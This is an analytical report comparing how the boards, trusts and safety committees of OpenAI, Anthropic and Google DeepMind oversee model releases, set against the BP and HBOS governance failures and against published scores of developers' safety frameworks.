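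The public has fewer ways to check on the committee. At least once a year, the company must publish a report showing progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it since. The campaigners want the report to cover when the committee has delayed models, what staff the committee has and what it knew about the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack. The California memorandum does not require any of this, so OpenAI could meet its obligation without disclosing any delays. The attorney general can ask about these matters in private, because senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. Directors must be available twice a year, but they come from the nonprofit's Mission and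 Strategy Committee, not the one that oversees safety.

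## Anthropic's trust-appointed directors before and after its 2026 share listing

An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, whereas the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit choose their own colleagues and successors. The trust's members may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company completed its listing on Nasdaq on 20 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The trust can still elect a majority of the board, but the new charter gives the seven co-founders a majority in most other shareholder votes and can give employees the final say over one of the trust's directors.

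### From the trustees to the chief executive

The trust has places for five trustees. It holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The board appoints and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company with the other managers. Trustees who thought Anthropic was being careless with a dangerous model could therefore replace directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive.

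When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that directors have strong reasons to favour profit, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them and companies often pay them in shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also weigh the public's interests, it said, but the public cannot dismiss them. Anthropic wanted a shareholder that had no interest in profit and could hold a majority of the board to account.

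The trust has a purpose that matches the company's, but no beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, the parties able to sue them would be the company they are supposed to watch and those shareholders.

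At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. According to Zinner, it gained the right to elect four of seven in February 2026. In April Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that the trust's appointees now formed a majority of the board.

That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a release and the other three to go ahead, Amodei would have decided.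 The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, as loops urged.

### What the trustees may do and what they learn

The prospectus of 26 October expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Apart from choosing directors, their main role, as Anthropic describes it, is to advise the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI.

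A Wall Street Journal article published four days before the prospectus described a larger role for the trust than the prospectus did. According to the German version, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The two accounts may both be right, since the trust could veto a few exceptional decisions without having authority over daily management. Anthropic's safety framework contains one such veto, over certain risky decisions to proceed.

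Anthropic must warn the trustees before taking certain major steps. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, according to loops. The warning does not let the trustees block a step, but it gives them time to raise the matter with the directors they elected.

Trustees can also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, under an agreement that Morley and colleagues described in 2023. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Trustees are better placed than BP's safety committee, which depended on summaries from head office. They could ask for the full results of a safety test, but they would first have to know that the test existed and that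 something about it was worth checking. At least three of the four current trustees also have demanding jobs elsewhere.

### Who sits on the trust and the board

When Anthropic filed its final prospectus, four people sat on the trust and one place was vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
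- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Only Shah remains; those who have left include Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Such a body may be adequate for choosing directors, but it is at a disadvantage when trustees have to judge a technical risk themselves.

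At the end of October, the board had two executives, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. The non-executives were Narasimhan; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. One seat was empty. Before the listing, Razavi held a seat filled by a vote of investors with preferred shares, but the new structure has no such seat. A September draft of the prospectus reserved the third of the seats the trust does not control for a director still to be named, according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

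Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is lead independent director, according to another Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry where companies must prove a product safe before selling it. But neither he nor Liddell has a background in machine learning, while two members of OpenAI's safety committee do. On technical questions, Anthropic's committee is closer to the HBOS directors who oversaw lending without having been bankers, and it needs advisers who can tell it what a test report leaves out.

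Under the UK Code, Anthropic would have to explain why its chair is an executive and the chief executive's sister. She also sits on the nominating and governance committee, which Nasdaq normally requires to be fully independent. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The trust was meant to check the executives, but the exemption it creates allows one of them to help choose directors.

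The trustees' independence is also open to question. They have no financial stake in the company, and they serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Since 2023 they have chosen their own successors by majority vote, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might one day want a senior post at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and the ban on financial stakes does not remove that reason.

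Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes him as saying that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

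### The founders' share and the employees' vote

In September 2026 Anthropic asked shareholders to approve voting control for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on 26 October, set out five classes of shares after the listing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
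|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

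In general votes, shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the co-founders decides how to cast the Class F vote. If they cannot agree, it is split the same way as the Class A shareholders' votes. Issuing more shares does not dilute the Class F vote, so the founders could sell or give away nearly all their other shares and still control these decisions.

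One of the four trust seats, held by a "designated" director, is less secure than the others, according to TechCrunch's account of the prospectus, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees.

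This check matters because the trust can fill three seats freely and the founders can fill three, so the designated seat decides who has the majority. If the trustees wanted a board that would dismiss Dario Amodei, they might need the employees' consent to the fourth director. Mowshowitz is right that the trust cannot count on a majority if the founders and employees both oppose it. But he also reads the prospectus as allowing the two groups together to overrule the trust. That is too broad by TechCrunch's description, since the employees vote on one seat and cannot undo a board decision.

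At OpenAI in 2023, employees reversed a dismissal by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they now also have a formal vote that could prevent such a dispute or start one earlier. They might use the vote to protect the safety mission, or equally to protect a chief executive they like or the value of their shares.

A trust-appointed director at Anthropic is better protected from removal than an independent director at an ordinary UK company, because neither the founders nor public investors can remove the trust's directors in the general shareholder vote. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan therefore need to keep the trustees' confidence but need not worry about a shareholder revolt over a delayed model. Directors in the other three seats depend on the founders.

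The founders could lose control, because the Class F share lapses if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried warns that such arrangements have to work with successors less congenial than the people now in charge.

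Big technology companies have money at stake in Anthropic but little formal power over it. After the listing, Amazon owned about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, both in Class N shares. Zinner points out that suppliers also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. There is no evidence that any of them has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. But Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, almost all for computing, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Directors who want to hold back a model know that Anthropic will still have to pay these bills. However, the cash from the listing would cover that year's commitments with about $46 billion to spare, so Anthropic can afford a delay more easily than it could a few months earlier.

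### Can shareholders end the trust?

The most serious criticism of the trust is that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or cancel it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued this well before the listing, and added that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust, explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Otherwise, amendments need the agreement of both the trustees and the shareholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could also amend the arrangement between themselves.

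Anthropic called the shareholders' power a "failsafe". It argued that such a trust was untried and that the first design was unlikely to be right. The majority required would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The argument has some force. OpenAI's investors had no way to remove its directors in 2023, so they put pressure on them through staff and money. A company may also find it hard to raise billions from investors who can never correct a trustee's mistake.

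The size of the required majority is less clear. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online reference work and not a primary source, lists approval by 75% of a certain group of votes as one of two alternative routes that applied until November 2025. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an older version of the charter also required approval from both the shareholders and at least 75% of the board to change the sections on the trust's share. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three of the four elected by the trust. But loops found no provision in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism is in the trust's own agreement.

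The listing may have changed who could assemble such a majority. If ending the trust takes 75% of general votes and the founders' special share counts, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9%, which is about half of the Class A votes. They own some of those themselves, about 240 million shares each. Outside investors could not reach 75% without the founders, so the trust would be safer than before from investors acting alone but more dependent on the goodwill of the executives it is supposed to check. Press coverage of the listing does not establish whether these assumptions are correct.

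In early October neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement may matter as much as the trust agreement, because loops thought it could bind the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Anthropic should publish both immediately, loops argued, without waiting for the listing. Without the exact terms, outsiders cannot easily assess a trustee's threat to replace the board, and AI Lab Watch's complaint is still partly valid. The trust has since chosen a majority of the board, so it has some power, but there is no known case in which it used that power against the wishes of Anthropic's founders or shareholders.

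### Changing the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed the company to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust, whose trustees could object but had no veto.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, was more specific about who decided what. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, judged whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust. Non-executives could therefore object before a release, but the decision belonged to two executives who were also founders.

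A change in May 2025 shows how an amendment can solve a compliance problem. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules than it had applied to earlier models. About a week before the release, it narrowed those rules in version 2.2 of the policy, which no longer required protection against some employees who might steal a model. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since it is extremely difficult to protect a model from people who need access to it for their work. But the change meant that a release that might have breached the old version complied with the new one.

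In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short, even if rivals did not pause, and relied more on published reports about the risks of Anthropic's models. It also required the trustees, as well as the board, to approve any decision to go ahead that relies partly on a comparison with rivals' models. In April, the trustees gained the power to request outside review of risk reports. The policy became less strict about when Anthropic must stop, but non-executives and trustees gained more influence over some decisions to continue.

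If the current policy forbade releasing a model until staff had finished a particular test, and Dario Amodei did not want to wait, he could ask the board to remove the requirement. If four of the seven directors agreed in good faith, the company could release the model without breaking its policy. SB 53 would require Anthropic to publish the change but not to keep the test. A trustee who objected could try to replace the directors, but customers would already have the model by then.

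The power to amend also helps the non-executives, because the same four directors could refuse the change or insist on a stricter rule in exchange. If the trust has filled all its seats and its directors vote together, the founders cannot force an amendment through the board. This power over the policy is stronger than any the BP committee had, but it covers only decisions that must go to the board under the policy. Just before the listing, Frazier said he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board may therefore never vote on an ordinary release that requires no amendment and no argument about rivals' risks.

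### Mythos, the November delay and METR

The best evidence of enforcement would be a case in which Anthropic's directors or trustees stopped something its executives wanted to do, but no such case is publicly known. Zico Kolter has testified that OpenAI's committee twice requested a delay, but nobody has given comparable evidence about Anthropic's board or its trust.

The limited release of Mythos Preview is one possible example. Anthropic gave only selected users access to the model because it was unusually good at cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the September draft of the prospectus presented this as a safety measure. The trustees' role includes advising on such decisions, but management could reject their advice. Even if management followed it, that would be evidence that the trustees had influence, not that they could enforce a decision.

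A clearer case of restraint came ten days after the listing. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

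Amodei made the announcement as chief executive. It is not publicly known whether the board voted on the delay, whether the trustees asked for it, or whether either could have imposed it if he had refused. The decision surprised those who had accepted Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. It suggests that Amodei is willing to make some sacrifice for safety soon after taking public investors' money. That is reassuring about him, but it is weak evidence of what non-executives could do if his successor were less willing.

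The sacrifice also appears modest so far. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press before the listing that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). A board could prepare for that test by turning the November promises into rules. For example, if the board wrote the 14-day wait into the Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei would need the directors' approval to drop it, which he doesn't need if the wait exists only in his announcement.

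Directors who want to enforce such a rule also need to know whether staff are following it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI, by contrast, can ask its assessors to delay publication.

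The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate, because METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to stop. METR is useful to the non-executives because its staff can see things the executives have left out of board papers. Narasimhan and Liddell could ask METR's staff whether management's account of a model matches what they have seen, and whether anyone has refused them access. The two directors would need to ask before the model's release, because a critical METR report published afterwards could not stop it.

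## Google DeepMind: a UK company wholly owned by a US parent

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Its UK company is DeepMind Technologies Limited, whose directors, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, owe all the duties in the Companies Act 2006. But Alphabet, Google's US parent, owns all of DeepMind Technologies Limited, and the people who run Google DeepMind do not sit on the UK company's board.

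### Two directors and one share

Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, in the UK's official register, lists two current directors. Kenneth Yi, an American attorney, joined the board in January 2014, when Google bought the company. Valentine Bohan, an Irish business executive, joined in December 2022. Yi was the only director for the nine weeks before Bohan joined, which the law allows in a private company. Bohan was still approving the company's filings in July 2026, according to *Published reports* (2026), a government record of how promptly companies pay their suppliers.

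The register does not list the directors' employers, but Yi's address is Google's headquarters in California and Bohan's is its Dublin office, so neither appears to be independent as the UK Code defines it. Another UK company, DeepMind Holdings, owns the company's only share. It can dismiss Yi, but he is also one of its two directors. The other is Paul Manicle, a regional controller in Dublin (Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)*).

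Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it for years, left the company's board in 2014. By early August 2026 he had handed over daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis had become "Chair of GDM" and Alphabet's chief scientist, but he does not chair the UK company's board in the legal sense. He also holds an executive post at the parent, and under the UK Code a chief executive should not normally go on to chair the same company.

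DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describe a research contractor to other Alphabet companies. DeepMind earned £1,325 million from research and development for them. They also employ its entire workforce and charged it about £1,012 million for staff and related costs.

In the report, the directors name competition, changing laws and the loss of talented staff as the principal risks. They do not mention the risk that a model could cause serious harm. They state that they delegate operational decisions to managers, who give Alphabet's board relevant information on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance. The company's own directors then receive that information, so they depend on what managers have chosen to tell Alphabet's board.

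### Why no governance code applies

Since the UK Code does not cover private companies, the nearest standard for DeepMind is the Wates Principles, which the FRC published in 2018. The six principles concern a company's purpose, its board's composition, directors' responsibilities, opportunity and risk, pay, and relations with stakeholders. A company that adopts them explains how it applies each one. Its board should have a size and mix of skills that suit the business, and procedures that support independent challenge, but the principles do not require it to have independent directors.

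DeepMind appears to be too small to have to make even this disclosure. A private company must publish a statement of its governance arrangements if it has more than 2,000 employees, or if it has both turnover above £200 million and total assets above £2 billion. DeepMind's turnover is more than six times the turnover threshold, but its assets were only £687 million and its workforce is on other companies' payrolls. Its 2024 accounts do not name a governance code. The rule misses one of the most important AI companies in the country, though there is no evidence that Alphabet arranged its staff and assets to avoid it.

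### Promises of outside control, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind's board was more varied before the sale. Its three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat with three other directors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also helped found a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. Tallinn was an investor, so the UK Code might not have counted him as independent, but he had a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI and did not work for Google. All six directors resigned on 24 January 2014, and Yi and two others replaced them the same day.

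The founders obtained a promise of oversight rather than board seats. Press reports at the time of the sale said that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never published the ethics board's members or powers, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever stopped anything.

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on LessWrong, asserts that Hassabis also sold the company on condition that Google not allow its models to be used for purposes such as autonomous weapons. According to the post, Google has since agreed to broad use of its models by the US Department of War, and Alex Turner resigned after trying to prevent the agreement. The terms of the 2014 sale are not public, and the post is weak evidence of them. But any such condition would have been a contract term, which someone with rights under the contract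 would have to enforce. The founders had sold their shares, given up their votes on the board and gone to work for the buyer.

DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. One idea was a structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. This could have given outside directors a vote that Alphabet could not easily take away. But Alphabet already owned the company and could refuse without losing anything it had paid for. DeepMind also needs Alphabet's money, and its directors still rely on a written assurance of financial support from Google LLC when they sign the accounts.

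Google also had a separate, much shorter-lived council of outside advisers. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced it for the whole of Google on 26 March 2019. Google closed it on 4 April after employees protested about one of its members, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council could only advise, so it could not have enforced a safety commitment even if it had lasted.

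### Whose interests a subsidiary's directors serve

Yi and Bohan owe their duties to DeepMind Technologies, not to Google or Alphabet, because English law treats each company in a group as a separate legal person. In *Charterbridge v Lloyds Bank* (1969), directors had considered the interests of the group but not those of their own company separately. The judge asked whether an honest and intelligent person in their position could reasonably have believed that the transaction benefited that company. If Google asked DeepMind to accept unlimited liability for a dangerous model and offered nothing in return, DeepMind's directors could not agree simply because Google wanted it.

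This separation gives less protection than it seems to. Section 172 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, and DeepMind has only one member. As long as the company can pay its debts, acting in its interests usually means doing what its parent wants. Directors must still exercise independent judgement, but Companies House records that DeepMind Holdings has the right to appoint and remove them. DeepMind Holdings can also rewrite the articles and forgive most breaches of duty.

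Under section 251 of the Companies Act, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Shadow directors owe directors' general duties so far as those can apply to them. But under the same section, a parent company does not become a shadow director for the purposes of those duties only because its subsidiary's directors habitually follow its instructions. Without this exception, almost every parent would owe duties to its subsidiaries.

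If Google told Yi and Bohan to approve a project that broke its safety framework, and they did so without thinking, they could breach their duty to exercise independent judgement. Google would not breach a director's duty merely by giving the instruction.

The exception protects only companies, so an individual executive who personally controlled the board could in theory be a shadow director, although a court might well treat the instructions as the parent's own. The exception also does not cover wrongful trading, the claim that liquidators brought against the directors of BHS. But wrongful trading requires an insolvency, which is very unlikely for a company that Google supports.

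### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In two of the commitments, quoted in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, signatories agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in the assessment. They also agreed to assign internal responsibility for keeping the commitments, which do not mention boards of directors.

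Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google would not say whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, although the institute had received earlier versions of Gemini. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added details of its tests for dangerous capabilities, and concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking.

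On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its word. Their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), went to Hassabis as chief executive. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable;
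- name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute. It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model. But it said it had given the institute access only after the release. In April a Google product manager had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental" and said that safety tests had already taken place.

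The complaint is weakest on timing, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing a report. Google may also have assessed the risks before release, as it promised, without telling anyone the results. The complaint is stronger on outside testers, whose role Google had promised to explain. Google's April document mentioned them without naming any, and the company identified them only after the parliamentarians complained. The "experimental" label is also a weak defence, since Google had offered the model to all its free users within days.

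Neither DeepMind Technologies' board nor Alphabet's is known to have acted on the complaint, and the government did not rule on it. When asked in July whether Google had complied, the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and welcomed Google's safety framework (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). A non-executive with access to the release plan could have asked in March, without any technical expertise, when the report would appear and whether the institute would see the model first.

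Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. It published a safety report at launch, gave the AI Security Institute early access and named several other outside testers, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Public criticism and new legal requirements may both have contributed, but there is no evidence that directors asked for these steps.

### Who reviews a model now

Four internal bodies have a part in overseeing Google DeepMind's models.

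| Body | Role | Known members |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Not published |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Checks research and projects against Google's AI principles | Co-chaired by executives Lila Ibrahim and Helen King |
| AGI Safety Council | Works on extreme risks from future systems | Led by Shane Legg |
| AGI Futures Council | Advises Alphabet's board and management on long-term risks and opportunities | Google's senior managers and some Alphabet directors |

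Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* is the source for the details of the two middle bodies, and it names only the company's own senior staff. No outsider is publicly known to sit on either council or the Launch Review forum. Outside organisations test models, but no published document gives them a vote on release.

The AGI Futures Council is the most likely place to find a non-executive director. Alphabet has an independent chair, John Hennessy, and its main board committees consisted entirely of independent directors in 2024, according to Fintool's *Marty Chavez*. But Pichai and Google's founders are also Alphabet directors, and Google has not said which directors joined the council. Even if all of them are independent, the council makes recommendations about the long term, while the Launch Review forum decides whether to release a particular model.

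*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the company's safety framework by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports the earlier warning levels and stronger security added in April 2026 but finds the new section on governance thin. The section assigns responsibilities in general terms and mentions ways to escalate a disagreement, but it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The review also notes that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind", which makes it even harder to treat the framework as a promise that the UK company's board must keep.

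The missing decision-maker matters most where the framework leaves room for judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets staff consider what other companies' models can already do when assessing whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. At Anthropic, the directors and the trust must both approve a decision that relies on such a comparison, but Google's framework has no equivalent requirement.

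### If Alphabet appointed an independent director

If Alphabet added a respected AI safety researcher to the board of DeepMind Technologies as an independent director, the other two directors could outvote the researcher every time. Even a majority of independent directors would control only a research contractor. They could refuse to let the company supply research for a model they thought unsafe, but other Alphabet companies employ its researchers and could reassign them. They also could not stop Google from releasing a model it already had.

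The director would have a better chance of obtaining information. Directors are entitled to inspect their company's records, although the results of a safety test might belong to Google. They must also approve the annual strategic report, and a director who knows it breaks the legal requirements commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent its approval. In the 2024 report, the board stated that the company's policies and processes "effectively identify, evaluate, manage and mitigate" its risks. Before agreeing to such a statement, an independent director could ask to see the evidence for it, including the safety cases for recent models. Any refusal would then be on record, even if the other two directors approved the report.

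Alphabet could remove a director who caused it trouble, and protections written into the company's articles would not prevent this for long. Under section 22 of the Companies Act, even an entrenched article, one that is deliberately hard to change, can be changed if all the members agree, and Google DeepMind has only one member. Effective protection would need a second shareholder, such as an outside trust holding a special share with the right to appoint a director. Alphabet could not normally cancel that right without the trust's consent.

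Even then, the director would need a say over Gemini itself. Google could agree by contract not to release a model without the UK board's approval, or it could give an independent person a vote on the Launch Review forum and direct access to Alphabet's independent directors. The second arrangement would be simpler and would involve that person directly in Google's release decisions.

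## What the boards had in common and where they differed

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three AI developers where no non-executive is known to have a vote on releasing a model. The table compares it with the other five cases on the four criteria.

| Case | Power | Information | Independence | Protection from removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, 2005–10 | Committee monitored managers but did not approve decisions | Summaries that managers wrote | Non-executives only | Good, with no controlling owner | Two fatal disasters |
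| HBOS, to 2008 | Board set strategy and risk limits | Crowded, optimistic papers that few directors could judge | No dominant owner or chief executive | Good | Bank nearly ran out of money |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive with one executive's vote | Mostly from the chief executive, until colleagues complained | Non-executives held no equity | Strong in law, weak against a staff walkout | Chief executive back within five days |
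| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt a release | Mostly managers' briefings | Two members serve only the nonprofit, others also serve the company | Nonprofit's directors can change the members | Two formal delays |
| Anthropic | Trust can fill four of seven seats; board votes on policy changes | Trustees can request it; METR works on site | Trustees have no financial stake | Founders cannot remove the trust's directors | No known case of overruling executives |
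| Google DeepMind | No known vote on releases | What managers pass on | UK directors appear to work for Google | None against the parent | Late safety report in 2025, no known board action |

Where the public record is detailed enough to tell, the non-executives relied for information on the executives they were supposed to oversee. BP's and HBOS's directors were hard to remove, but their job security did little good because they did not know what to object to. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive and did so in 2023, but on evidence they had not checked and could not publish.

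OpenAI's safety committee is the only body in the table known to have delayed a release. Its narrow power and its briefings before major releases probably helped, but six cases are too few to prove it. Investigators wrote about BP and HBOS because they failed, and a committee that quietly prevented an accident would have left much less of a record.

### How twelve developers describe their boards

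Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria, which allows a wider comparison. Scores could range from 0%, for a practice the framework does not mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

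Two of the criteria are whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk and whether a body outside the board does so. Together they make up only 5% of a company's total score. The table shows both, along with two others that affect what directors learn, for the five leading US developers and Naver, a South Korean internet company.

| Developer | Board committee | Body outside the board | Internal audit | Staff can speak up |
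|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the other six companies scored above 10% for a board committee, and all six scored zero for a body outside the board. OpenAI did well because its framework lets the board reverse a decision by managers. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. Anthropic lost marks for having no designated risk committee but gained them for its trust.

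These scores measure what a company has written down, which may be better or worse than what it does. BP's safety committee might well have scored highly. xAI scored 75% for letting staff speak up, but in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) it got an F for governance and accountability, a category that includes whistleblowing. For that index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on their practices as well as their documents. Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+.

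A company that combined the best governance practices found among the twelve would score 75% for governance as a whole, but the median score is 20%. The gap is wider than in any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because banks, airlines and nuclear operators developed risk committees and internal audit long ago, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI. If they are right, developers could improve their boards without waiting for better science.

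Several of the frameworks have changed since the scoring. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is now at version 3.4, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which the company updated in April 2026. Anthropic's board has since gained a safety and risk committee, so its 25% score is probably out of date. OpenAI has added its second framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta and xAI have also updated theirs.

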